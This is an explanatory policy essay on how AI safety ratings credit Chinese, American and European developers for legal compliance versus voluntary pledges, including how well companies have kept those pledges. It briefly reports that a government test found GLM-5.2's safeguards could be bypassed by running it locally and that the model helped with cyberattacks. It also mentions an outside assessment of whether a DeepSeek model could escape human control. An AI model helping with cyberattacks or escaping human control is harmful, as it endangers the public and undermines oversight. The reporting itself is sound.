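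The results were very different for questions about dangerous virology. On a test of whether models refuse such questions, where a lower score is better, the three Chinese models scored between 98.4 and 100, while Anthropic's scored 42.3. No Chinese rule requires companies to run a test like this. The lack of a rule cannot be the whole explanation, because Google's model scored 99.5 and Mistral's scored 100. Still, the scores suggest that good results on the harms Chinese law covers are a poor guide to results on the harms it leaves out.

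### The Summer 2026 grades

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
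| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The three failing companies come from the United States, China and Europe, and the Future of Life Institute concluded that inadequate safety was a global problem. The Chinese companies are no longer at the bottom as a group. All three Chinese companies scored higher than Mistral, and two of them also scored higher than xAI, which has a published safety framework.

The institute wrote of each of the three companies that its rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". This presumably means that most of the credit they earned came from the law. If so, the comment fits DeepSeek better than the other two. All three work under the same national rules, so if reviewers gave them equal credit for those rules, that credit could hardly have exceeded DeepSeek's entire score of 0.47, about half of what Z.ai and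 Alibaba earned. (Poor results elsewhere may have hidden some of DeepSeek's credit, since each domain grade is a single overall judgement.) The rest of Z.ai's and Alibaba's scores must have come from things the companies did themselves. The institute credits Z.ai with some proactive safety research and Alibaba with unusually good benchmark results.

The harshest criticism was that deferring entirely to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity". The institute was discussing existential safety, meaning a company's plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, rather than obeying the law in general. Chinese law does not require such a plan, so a company that only follows the law will not have one. Meta, xAI and Mistral also failed this domain, and the institute did not accuse them of deferring to anyone.

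Half a year earlier, the Future of Life Institute had praised Z.ai for its willingness to defer to external authorities in an emergency. The two remarks are compatible, because accepting outside authority in a crisis is different from having no other plan. But they show that deferring to the state can earn or lose a company credit, depending on what the reviewer compares it with.

American companies did not get the equivalent comment, although some of their recent progress also follows the law closely. Meta says in its April 2026 framework that it will assess catastrophic risk from internal use of its models and, where appropriate, send summaries to the authorities. SB 53 requires something very similar, and Meta's procedure for staff complaints uses the statute's phrase "specific and substantial danger". The Future of Life Institute listed the framework as progress, and Meta's grade for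 Safety Frameworks rose from D+ to C-. The institute noted that five Western companies had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but it did not suggest that Meta's rating reflected California's regulatory environment.

Anthropic's column in the same domain combines its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy with the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with SB 53 and other laws. The framework adds material that the policy lacks, including risk tiers for cyberattacks and for harmful manipulation. Reviewers gave the two documents a single grade, so any credit they gave the legally required text counted toward it, with no visible deduction because the text was compulsory.

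This difference in treatment has a reasonable defence. SB 53 requires companies to write a framework but leaves most of the content to them, so a good one is largely the company's own work. A Chinese company that labels its images is following a fairly detailed specification. This defence justifies crediting Meta for the quality of its framework, but not for merely having one.

### Four companies without a framework

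Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral have published no safety framework, so they show most clearly how much credit companies get for signing alone. The table also gives their grades for Information Sharing, the domain where signing the Seoul commitments or the EU code is an indicator.

| Company | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments | EU code of practice | Safety Frameworks | Information Sharing |
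|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Signed | Signed | No public position | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | Signed | No public position | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | Signed | No public position | F | D- |
| Mistral | Signed | Not signed | Signed in full | F | D- |

On the written scale, all four companies should probably have received an F for Safety Frameworks. The Future of Life Institute explains that they gained credit only for signing relevant commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as generic, though Z.ai and Alibaba also gained a little for having dedicated safety teams.

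The increase was small. Judging by the overall grades, a D- seems to cover averages from 0.7 to just under 1.0. Safety Frameworks is one of six domains, so signatures and safety teams together added at most 0.17 to Z.ai's or Alibaba's overall score. Without them, both companies would have narrowly kept their overall D-.

Comparing the companies in pairs suggests that signatures did not decide the grades:

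- Alibaba and DeepSeek have signed exactly the same things, yet Alibaba has a D- and DeepSeek an F. Something else must account for the difference, and the safety team is the obvious candidate.
- Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments and Alibaba did not, but they have the same grade.
- Mistral signed the Seoul commitments, which ask for much more than the Chinese ones, as well as the EU code. It still did no better than DeepSeek.

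Alibaba's grades also support this reading. Its Safety Frameworks grade rose from an F in Winter 2025 to a D- in Summer 2026, with no new framework or signed pledge in between.

None of this measures how much a signature counts, mainly because all four companies have signed something, so there is no unsigned company to compare them with. They also differ in their safety teams, and only Z.ai answered the institute's survey. The entire difference between Alibaba's and DeepSeek's grades could also come from one reviewer. If three of five reviewers gave a company a D and two gave it an F, its average would be 0.6 and its published grade an F. If one of those two had given it a D instead, the average would be 0.8 and the grade a D-.

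Signing may even have counted against Mistral. It promised at Seoul to publish a framework but did not, and reviewers could see that promise in its column of the Safety Frameworks sheets. Z.ai broke the same promise, but its column there lists only the Chinese commitments, which don't require a framework. Z.ai's Seoul signature appears in the Information Sharing sheet, with a note that the framework is unpublished. A reviewer who graded only Safety Frameworks and didn't already know about Z.ai's promise would have had no reason to mark the company down for breaking it.

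Signatures did not decide the Information Sharing grades either, even though they count as indicators there. Five of the domain's ten indicators concern voluntary cooperation: the Seoul commitments, the EU code, a G7 reporting scheme, the Future of Life Institute's own survey and a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Alibaba took part in none of them and got a D, slightly above the D- for Mistral, which has two signatures. One possible reason is that Alibaba's entry for incident reporting lists Chinese law while Mistral's is empty, in which case a legal duty outweighed two pledges. But the institute also describes Mistral as the most dismissive company about severe risks, and that may have mattered more.

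#### Where the Chinese commitments appear

The Chinese commitments have no indicator of their own. The Seoul indicator lists DeepSeek and Alibaba as "Not Signed", and its sheet does not list the Chinese pledge as an alternative. The institute was more careful with the G7 scheme. Where Chinese companies had no report, it noted that they are not based in a G7 country.

The commitments appear instead in the Safety Frameworks sheets, where the institute quotes them in place of a company's own framework and labels them "just for reference". Some entries clearly show that a framework is missing. The Chinese companies' entry for risk tolerance is the promise to define "realistic" baselines, while Mistral's is the Seoul promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk. The Chinese companies' entry for turning that tolerance into measurable limits is "Not Applicable".

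The Future of Life Institute also seems to have quoted the wrong version of the pledge. Its sheets give the July 2025 text, which includes a seventh commitment, but the companies signed the December 2024 version. The error probably made little difference to the grades, because signing earned so little credit, but it would matter in a rating that awarded points for each promise.

### Ratings based on published documents

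SaferAI's method for scoring frameworks leaves much less to the reviewer's judgment. As Stelling and colleagues describe it, the assessor marks a company's published framework on 65 criteria, which gives a total between 0 and 100%. The twelve frameworks in their 2025 paper scored between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

The total is in effect a weighted sum:

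$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{65} w_i s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the framework's mark on criterion $i$, between 0 and 100%, and $w_i$ is the criterion's share of the total. The formula has no term for the source of an obligation. A promise to hire an outside auditor every year gets the same marks whether the company volunteered it or Illinois will soon require it. A framework published to comply with SB 53 therefore loses no marks for being legally required, and is graded only on its contents. A company that did only the minimum the statute requires could score near the bottom of the scale.

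SaferAI's method gives no credit for the Chinese commitments because they are an industry text rather than a company's framework. The 2025 paper covers no Chinese companies. It leaves out companies without a framework, while the Future of Life Institute grades them. The two ratings assess similar things, since the institute takes its four Safety Frameworks indicators and some of the underlying evidence from SaferAI. But DeepSeek gets an F from the institute and has no entry in SaferAI's rating, which readers could easily misread as neutral.

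The Future of Life Institute also draws on AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman on how companies try to prevent catastrophic risks. The scorecard rated only one Chinese company, DeepSeek, and gave no separate credit for the Chinese commitments. Stein-Perlman last updated it in September 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so it did not cover frameworks that American law requires. It judged companies on their safety work, and unpublished legal filings would not have helped a company much.

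Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index uses 100 indicators to measure what developers disclose about their models. Documents that companies must publish by law count as much as any others. The summary of training content required by the EU's AI Act, for example, can earn points, but a Chinese security assessment can't because it stays confidential. A pledge helps a company's score only if the company discloses something about it. The December 2025 edition covered Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time and found that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40.

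The institute's own Seoul indicator tracks those commitments. It records who signed, whether each signatory has published a framework and, where the company answered, how far it has put the framework into practice. Anthropic reported that it had substantially implemented its policy, while OpenAI's implementation was still in progress. METR's comparison of company frameworks similarly records publication, without scores. In either case, a framework written because of SB 53 would count as keeping the Seoul promise, since the Seoul text sets no condition on why a company publishes one. The Chinese commitments don't count, and the index rates only one Chinese signatory of the Seoul text, Z.ai.

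| Rating | Does a document required by law count? | Do the Chinese commitments count? | Chinese companies covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, Summer 2026 | Yes, as much as each reviewer decides | As reference material, with no indicator | Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek |
| Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Yes, if it is a published framework | No | None |
| AI Lab Watch | Only as public evidence of safety work | No separate credit | DeepSeek |
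| Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 | Yes, if it is public | Only through what a company discloses | Alibaba, DeepSeek |
| METR's comparison, 2025 (unscored) | Yes, if it is a published framework | No | None |

Wang and colleagues' rating covers no Chinese company, because none had made pledges to the White House.

A Chinese developer seeking better ratings would therefore gain far more by publishing a framework than by signing another pledge. Publishing one would bring the developer into SaferAI's sample and give the institute's reviewers something to grade. The framework could consist largely of material the developer already produces for the regulator, such as its testing procedures and the names of the people responsible, but it would need new material on severe risks to score well.

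## Are legal duties kept more reliably than voluntary pledges?

In its guidance to reviewers, the Future of Life Institute says it does not know whether companies are more likely to keep their own voluntary commitments or to follow Chinese drafts and standards that are not yet in force. It expresses no such doubt about China's binding national statutes and regulations, which it calls the strongest influence on how companies there behave, because a company that breaks them can lose its licence or its place in an app store. It also says that companies widely adopt the recommended standards. These are good reasons to expect compliance, but the institute gives no compliance figures.

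To compare legal duties and voluntary pledges properly, a rater would need to know the share of each that companies keep. One careful study comes close to giving that figure for pledges, but nobody seems to have published one for legal duties.

### What sixteen companies did about their White House pledges

Wang and colleagues took their 30 points word for word from the eight commitments that companies made to the White House, then wrote a test for each point. Two of the four authors separately scored all 480 combinations of company and point. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team counted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports.

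The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), and Apple lowest, with four (13.3%). However, Apple had signed only that July, while the others had had at least 15 months since signing. Scores also varied very widely from one promise to another.

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 100% |
| Mark AI-made sound and images (the eight companies with such models) | 83.9% |
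| Share safety information with other companies | 56.3% |
| Reward outsiders for reporting flaws | 34.4% |
| Protect model weights | 17% |
| Share safety information with governments | 12.5% |
| Red-team for every risk the pledge names | 12.5% |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0% |

(The paper's abstract gives 17% for model weights and its results section gives 22.9%. Only the lower figure fits the rest of the data. Eleven companies scored zero on the three points involved and nobody scored more than two, so the average can't exceed 20.8%.)

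Companies scored highest where they had their own reasons to act, and much lower on work that customers never see. Every developer wants to advertise what its model can do. Most of the companies that make sound or images had an existing industry standard for marking them, and six of the eight sat on the steering committee of the body behind it.

The 53% figure could be higher or lower than the rate at which companies keep their word. It may be too low because a company could score zero simply for not disclosing what it had done. It may be too high because some of the scoring was generous. Companies with no sound or image models passed the marking test automatically, and Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The sizes of these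 errors are unknown.

A high score also doesn't show that the pledge changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the largest developers, averaged about 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged about 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect the early signatories scored higher because their business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, a company like OpenAI might have scored nearly as well without signing. The researchers want future pledges to require a progress report after about six months, partly so that outsiders can tell what companies would have done anyway.

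### The promise to publish a safety framework

The Seoul commitments can be tested more strictly because they specified a document and a deadline. In December 2025, ten months after that deadline, METR counted twelve safety frameworks. Twenty companies had signed by then, so at least eight had no framework that met METR's definition. The Future of Life Institute's index covers seven of the signatories and gives some detail about what they did next.

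| Signatory | Framework published by June 2026 | Implementation, as the institute records it | Pledge to pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Substantially complete | Now depends on competitors |
| OpenAI | Yes | In progress | Requirements may change with competitors' behaviour |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | In progress | Effectively void |
| Meta | Yes | Substantially complete | Weakened |
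| xAI | Yes | In progress | No change reported |
| Z.ai | No | None recorded | No framework |
| Mistral | No | None recorded | No framework |

All five companies with a framework are American, and all five had one before January 2026, when SB 53 began requiring large Californian developers to publish one. The dates therefore don't support crediting the law for the original frameworks. Anthropic's first framework dates from 2023, before the Seoul summit, so the Seoul promise can't explain it either. SB 53 may well explain some of the fuller versions that followed.

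The implementation column is much weaker evidence than the publication column, because a rater can quickly confirm that a framework exists but cannot easily confirm that the company's staff follow it on a busy release day. Anthropic's entry comes from its own survey answer, and the institute says it cannot check such claims and has to assume official reports are truthful.

Smaller promises have had mixed results. After unauthorised changes to its chatbot's instructions caused two scandals in early 2025, xAI began to publish those instructions and promised to keep them up to date. When the institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, the latest update was from December 2025. Meta has promised to publish a specification of how it intends its models to behave. It had not done so by June 2026, but this isn't a breach because it set no deadline.

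### Pledges that companies rewrote

Developers would give up the most by keeping the promise to pause, and that promise has the worst record. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, replaced binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, which the company expressly does not promise to follow alone. One of the index's reviewers described the change as a retreat from a unilateral pause to a "consideration" of one that depends on competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax requirements if competitors do less. Google DeepMind and Meta have also backed away from earlier versions of their promises.

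A pledge that depends on competitors is much weaker than it sounds. The index alone covers nine companies, and if one laggard is enough to release all the others, the condition for release will nearly always be met. Anthropic and OpenAI each said in 2026 that they supported having the option to slow or pause development, but on a similar condition: well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. Neither company defined what would start or end a pause.

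The Seoul text lets signatories change their approach if they explain the change publicly, so none of the four companies technically broke its pledge by rewriting it. A rater who counts only breaches would therefore record nothing, even though the most important promise has largely gone. It makes more sense to track separately whether a company does what its current text requires and whether that text still requires what it used to.

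A company may keep a voluntary limit even when its own government objects and it loses business. The institute notes that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, and lost the contract, because it objected to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses altogether, and all four reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Even the narrower limits are hard to verify. When interviewers asked Anthropic's chief executive about the company's possible role in a strike on a school, he said he did not know how the system had been used, but maintained that the use was within the company's red lines.

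The institute goes further and calls stated commitments an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice. Its argument rests mostly on the gap between what leaders say in public and how their companies lobby and compete. That gap is a fair reason to question their sincerity, but a company can lobby against a bill without breaking a promise to test its models.

Legislators can also weaken laws, as New York's did with the RAISE Act, but no developer could have made those changes by itself. A company can rewrite a voluntary policy whenever its board likes, and it has the most reason to do so when the policy is about to work against its interests.

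### What Chinese signatories have reported

The Chinese commitments set no deadline and did not require signatories to publish a document, so a rater can check little beyond what signatories chose to report. By July 2025, the pledge had 22 signatories, and 18 companies had given CAICT some account of their practices.

That is a good response rate for a voluntary request, particularly from an industry that publishes so little. It doesn't measure compliance, because the companies described their own work and the wording is loose enough that almost any honest description would fit it.

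The Chinese company Z.ai has since done safety work that the Interim Measures don't require. Inferential Gap's *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (2026) reported in August that in just over a month Z.ai had made two of the most significant safety moves by any Chinese developer: a staged release of its GLM-5.3 model and what the newsletter called a billion-dollar bet on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Z.ai had missed the Seoul deadline for a framework, so a broken promise is evidently a poor guide to whether a developer will do other safety work.

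### The enforcement record for legal duties

China has the longest record. Companies there had filed or registered 2,200 services by the end of October 2026, which shows that many of them comply with the duty. A rater can't calculate the compliance rate, though, because the regulator's notice doesn't give the number of services that should have filed.

Published penalties are harder to find. A headline in Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI* (2026), an unsigned news digest from May, reports that the internet regulator penalised CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI for breaking the rules on labelling AI content, and describes this as a move from warnings to penalties. The digest is a weak source, and its headline gives no amounts. If the report is right, ByteDance, which owns all three products and is one of China's largest developers, was breaking a clear and fairly easy-to-meet duty within eight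 months of the labelling measures taking effect. Like the privacy finding against Z.ai's Qingyan chatbot, the case suggests that companies don't always keep rules that are compulsory.

These cases also don't show that Chinese companies keep duties badly. Laws come with inspectors and pledges usually don't, so breaches of duties are more likely to be discovered. Suppose that 100 companies each have one duty and one pledge. Ten breach the duty, and inspectors catch five of them. Forty breach the pledge, but outsiders notice only four. Anyone counting known breaches would conclude that the pledge was more reliable, even though companies broke it four times as often.

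The European record is too short to calculate a compliance rate. The AI Office has had enforcement powers only since August 2026. Its first formal requests for information start an inquiry and aren't a finding that anyone broke the law. The legal duties also don't yet apply to some older models.

The American states are in a similar position, since California's law has been in force for only eleven months and the framework duties in New York and Illinois have not begun. Until California publishes its first totals of incident reports, companies' descriptions of their procedures provide a little evidence. Anthropic's compliance framework describes how staff identify a reportable event, notify an "AI Incident Commander", assemble a response team and report to the authorities within the statutory deadlines. OpenAI's survey answer that it had no written rule on notifying outside bodies suggests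 that companies can take a while to include a new duty in their internal rules, or at least in their survey answers. It doesn't show that OpenAI failed to report an incident.

The clearest case of a company obeying a legal order is Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 under federal export controls. Any customer could see that a public model was gone, so nobody had to trust Anthropic's account. The order also applied to one company and required one plain act. Most safety duties are less specific and harder to check. A duty to assess risk properly, for example, leaves much to the company's judgment, and usually only the regulator sees the result.

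### What outsiders can see of Chinese testing

China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed safety disclosures for 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to the particular model for only 31 releases (3.6%). Nine (1.1%) had such a result at or before launch. Another 13 had some safety disclosure but no result tied to the model, and SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for the remaining 813.

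At least seven of the nine companies signed the Chinese commitments, but the count doesn't quite prove that the pledge failed. The signatories promised information about each model's limits and risks and about their safety measures, but didn't specifically promise test results. The count also starts in 2021, years before either the pledge or the Interim Measures existed, and gives flagship models and minor variants equal weight. Figures for major releases since December 2024 would be a much better test. Without a matching count for American and European developers, the 3.6% doesn't measure how far behind Chinese companies are, although they plainly publish far fewer evaluations than the leading American companies.

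Most importantly, a missing disclosure does not show that no test was done. SemiAnalysis acknowledges that companies may have tested privately, and Chinese law makes this likely for many of the models, because the security assessment requires tests but does not require companies to publish them. Some of the 813 releases have therefore probably been through a fairly long test whose results no outsider has read.

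Treating a filing as proof that a company tested its model for severe risks is the opposite mistake, and just as easy to make. A company that files but publishes no results may have tested thoroughly or not at all, and the public record looks the same in both cases.

#### Tests by CAICT and CAISI

Independent testing can fill part of this gap if the testers name the models. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from the translation newsletter ChinAI, judges CAICT's programme the best of three Chinese ones for regular updates and says that its tests have found high risks in Chinese models. CAICT has access and official standing, but it anonymises most of the results it publishes. For example, it didn't say which models did badly in its July 2025 tests of 15 models from three companies. Those results are useful evidence about the industry, but a rater can't use them to take points from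 a developer.

CAICT works with the industry alliance to get companies to take part, and they may cooperate only on condition of anonymity. It also seems to publish less about the more unusual risks than it could. According to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, the benchmark has included topics such as "appeal for power", but the May 2025 update gave results only for hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact). All fifteen models covered in CAICT's later report hallucinated more than 10% of the time. That rate matters to anyone relying on a chatbot, but it doesn't measure severe risks.

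The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did name the model it assessed, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. CAISI found that the model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it used for comparison, and that they allowed the model to help develop cyberattacks. But GLM-5.2 appeared more resistant than other Chinese open-weight models to jailbreaks and to attacks that hijack an AI agent. CAISI adds that anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can get around its safeguards.

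CAISI is part of a government that treats China as a rival in AI, so a rater might reasonably want a second laboratory to repeat the tests. Even if the findings are accurate, they don't establish a breach, because the Chinese security assessment sets no separate pass mark for dangerous biology and Z.ai has not published the thresholds it promised at Seoul. Without a framework, outsiders also can't tell whether the company is keeping its other Seoul promises.

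### Comparing the same practice under both kinds of obligation

Companies mostly make pledges about different things from those the law requires. Labelling images, as a Chinese developer must, is cheap, visible and technically simple, while an American developer that pauses work on its best model gives up revenue and perhaps its lead. If the Chinese developer keeps its duty and the American one abandons its pledge, the most likely explanation is that labelling is easier than pausing. No law discussed here sets a capability level at which development must stop, so nobody has seen how well companies would keep such a duty.

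A fairer comparison would look at the same practice under a pledge and under a law, which is possible for only a few practices, such as marking AI-made content. Eight companies scored 83.9% on this under a voluntary pledge, before European law required it. In China, where labels are compulsory, the regulator has apparently had to penalise a major company over them. This doesn't show that pledges are kept more reliably, because the score is based on companies' own documents and the Chinese case on a regulator's inspection. It does show that companies sometimes mark their content without a law requiring it.

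Pledges look weaker when it comes to reporting dangers to governments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the White House point for this, through agreements that gave a US government institute access to their models. Google DeepMind says that it "aims" to tell the authorities if a model reaches a dangerous capability that it cannot contain, where this would help safety. The members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to share information about threats with one another, and the forum announced in February 2026 that they had done so, without saying which companies had shared anything or what it concerned. The laws in California and the EU improve on this sort of wording by setting deadlines, but the public can't yet see whether companies meet them.

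Wang and colleagues concluded in 2025 that there was little evidence to validate either voluntary or mandatory approaches to AI policy, and the evidence has improved less since then than one might hope. It does support the modest claim that legal duties are more durable, since developers have rewritten important pledges on their own authority but cannot rewrite a statute. It doesn't show that companies are generally more likely to do the work when the law requires it than when they have promised to do it. The evidence is even weaker for severe risks in China, where the binding rules contain no specific duty to test for them.

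California may eventually provide a better test, because its law turned the promises in developers' frameworks into legal duties. When xAI broke its policy over Grok 4 in 2025, the only consequence was criticism. If large developers now break fewer of these promises than before, and haven't made them vaguer, the law will be a plausible reason.

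## Should legal compliance earn the same credit as a voluntary framework?

There is too little evidence to show that companies keep legal duties far more often than pledges, so a rater can't give duties more credit for that reason and has to decide on other grounds. The question is clearest when only the source of the obligation differs. Suppose the law requires Firm A's pathogen test, Firm B's own policy promises the same test, and Firm A now publishes the same summary as Firm B. Should Firm B still get a better score?

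### What the rating is for

How much credit legal compliance should earn depends on the rating's purpose, and there are at least three. A hospital that wants to build on one of the two models needs to know how much harm the model might do, so for its purposes the firms should score the same. An engineer deciding where to work wants to know how a company is likely to behave where no rule applies. Firm B's voluntary test is a little evidence of this, but Firm A has had no chance to provide any because the law requires its test. A campaigner wants to use the rating to press companies to improve. Giving Firm A points for a test it must run anyway will not change what it does, but giving it points for a better test might.

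Published ratings tend to combine these purposes. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute said that its index was a tool for tracking corporate behaviour and aimed to strengthen incentives for responsible development. It looked for indicators that reveal differences in companies' investments and priorities, show that measures are in operation, and reward exceptional practice. Giving credit for a legal duty that every company obeys would recognise measures in operation, but would do little to reveal differences between companies or reward exceptional practice.

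A commenter on *Introducing AI Lab Watch* asked Zach Stein-Perlman whether his scorecard was meant to put pressure on the laboratories or to help safety researchers keep track of them. He replied that he had originally wanted attention, but had launched without a sharp goal, largely to get feedback on what the goals should be. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he called the later version mostly a collection of information and said he didn't feel great about the numbers. Grading companies requires deciding how much credit legal compliance earns, which a collection of information can leave open.

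### The case for equal credit

The simplest argument for equal credit is that a safety rating should measure how well a company protects the public, and a safeguard protects the public equally well whether the company chose it or had to adopt it.

If legally required and voluntary tests differ in quality, the rater should score that difference directly. A company that tests to satisfy an examiner may stop once it has passed, while a company that is worried about its model may keep looking. But a company that tests voluntarily and publishes the results for the sake of its reputation may also stop early.

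Companies under a legal duty sometimes do more than they must. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, wrote in a November 2026 Financial Times column that some Chinese companies had removed their AI agents from app stores to go beyond what new rules on companion chatbots required. She also reported that China's highest court had ruled in September that makers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for harm to people or property. A company that tests its model because it fears a lawsuit is neither following a specific instruction nor acting entirely by choice. A rater who credited companies by motive would have to classify such cases, and would rarely have the evidence to do so.

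Durability is another reason for equal credit. A safeguard is worth more to the public if it will still be there next year, and a company can change its own policy much more easily than it can change a law. Legally required safeguards should therefore earn at least as much credit as voluntary ones. One can object that the company did nothing to make the law durable, and that the same law binds its most careless competitor. That is a good objection if the rating measures character, but the hospital should care about whether anyone enforces the law, not who deserves praise. Gold Standard, which certifies carbon credits, compares projects only with laws and policies that authorities enforce, and a rater who credits durability should also check for enforcement.

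A company can make a commitment durable without a statute. The Future of Life Institute already has an indicator for whether a company's legal structure contains enforceable commitments that put safety before profit. A charter clause that the board cannot remove alone is probably less durable than a statute but more durable than a promise on a web page. A rater could credit all three on a single scale of durability.

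For Chinese companies, the most important argument is fairness between jurisdictions. Where the state sets the rules, a company has less reason to publish its own promises, because customers and officials look to the rules. It may also have less freedom to do so, if a promise that goes further than the rules could look like criticism of them. A rubric that rewards published promises then gives companies lower scores because of where they are based.

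One objection is that readers need the same standard for every company. The Future of Life Institute grades against absolute standards for this reason, regardless of a company's size or location. Applying an absolute standard to practices rather than promises would avoid favouring companies from countries where promises are common.

#### Implicit and explicit responsibility

Management scholars faced a similar problem when comparing American and European companies. In *Implicit and explicit CSR*, Matten and Moon (2008) asked why corporate social responsibility (CSR) differs between countries and why it changes. They restated and revised their answer in *Reflections on the 2018 Decade Award* (Matten and Moon, 2020).

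Matten and Moon define explicit responsibility as voluntary policies and programmes through which a company takes on a responsibility to society and says so. Implicit responsibility is the company's part in a wider set of institutions, whose values and rules often become compulsory requirements. Companies generally had less need to announce their responsibilities in countries whose institutions required more of them. American companies relied more on explicit responsibility and companies in post-war Europe more on implicit responsibility, although Matten and Moon expected to find some of each everywhere.

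A ranking of companies of that period by their published promises would probably have put the American companies ahead. It would have left out the worker protections and health care contributions that European companies provided because of law or custom.

Matten and Moon later found a similar bias in their own definition. In 2008 they had defined CSR as "clearly articulated and communicated" policies and practices that reflect a responsibility for some wider good. In 2020 they said they would drop the quoted words because those words leaned too far towards the explicit form. A rubric that scores only published frameworks has the same bias. McWilliams and Siegel, whose 2001 definition Matten and Moon quote, take the opposite view and count only actions that go beyond both the firm's interests and the law. Under that definition, Firm A's test isn't an act of social responsibility.

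A policy that looks voluntary may include things the company was already obliged to do. Matten and Moon describe how European companies began to present old obligations as their own policies, so that their reports now include figures on matters long governed by law or custom. An AI developer could similarly publish its regulatory filings as a "safety framework". This would help readers learn what the company does, but a rater who gave the document extra credit for being voluntary would be rewarding the company for renaming its filings.

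The comparison supports the premise that promises are a poor measure of responsibility across countries, but it does not show that Chinese companies quietly do as much about severe risks as American companies say they do. Matten and Moon deliberately avoided defining responsibility in a way that separates it from window dressing, and left that judgement to others. Their European and American examples also covered some of the same subjects, such as employee welfare, while Chinese duties and Western safety frameworks mostly concern different risks.

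A theory about national systems also cannot explain why Z.ai and DeepSeek, which work under the same rules, behave differently. Bjørn-Tore Blindheim, whose abstract appears in Social Science Space's *CSR* (2012), proposed refining the framework to account for variation within a country and the role of individual managers.

Recent events weaken the claim that Chinese companies have little room for voluntary commitments. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Tencent published an 81-page system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for its Hy4 model. The card included independent tests for frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control, and Moonshot AI reduced the hacking abilities of its latest model. The Interim Measures require none of these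 steps. Chinese companies may previously have had less reason than American ones to take such steps, but Thorbecke thinks domestic pressure, including the plans for legislation, is now giving them a reason.

The fairness argument therefore justifies full credit for a Chinese company's legally required practices when they address the risk being scored. It does not justify credit for a framework that the company could have published but did not, or for merely being subject to a law. The Future of Life Institute, for example, regards the EU as a leader in AI safety regulation but ranks Mistral, a French company, last in its index.

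### The case against equal credit

One argument against equal credit is that a rating assesses companies, not states. If a country requires every company to run a test, running it does not distinguish a careful company from a careless one, so it should not improve the rating of either.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of all companies are careful and that no law requires the test. If 80% of careful companies and 20% of careless ones run it anyway, a rater who sees a test can be 80% confident that the company is careful. Now suppose a law raises those shares to 98% and 90%. A rater who sees a test can then be only 52% confident, barely above the 50% they would assume without any evidence. If a company has not run the test, the chance that it is careful falls to 17%. So when a rater is judging a company's character, compliance deserves very little credit, but a breach deserves a large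 deduction.

The argument applies best to detailed rules. Where a law leaves most decisions to the company, as SB 53 does with the contents of a framework, how the company complies can still show a good deal about its judgement.

#### The rule in carbon crediting

If a rating is meant to change behaviour, that is another reason to give less credit for compliance. Points work as an incentive only where a company has a choice, and it has no lawful choice about a legal duty, so points for obeying one add no incentive.

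Carbon markets have made this reasoning a formal rule. A project that reduces greenhouse gas emissions can earn credits only if the reduction is additional. UNFCCC's *Demonstration of additionality in mechanism methodologies*, whose current version took effect on 21 May 2026, governs the carbon market under Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement. It limits credits to reductions beyond what any law, permit or court order requires, with an exception for laws that themselves rely on the market. A landfill operator that is legally required to capture gas earns no credits for doing so, while an operator using identical equipment in a country without such a law may earn them.

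The standard also counts laws that require an activity indirectly, for example by setting a required level of performance or ruling out the alternatives. Under this approach, China's recommended standards and the EU's code of practice would count as legal requirements wherever a company had no other realistic way to comply.

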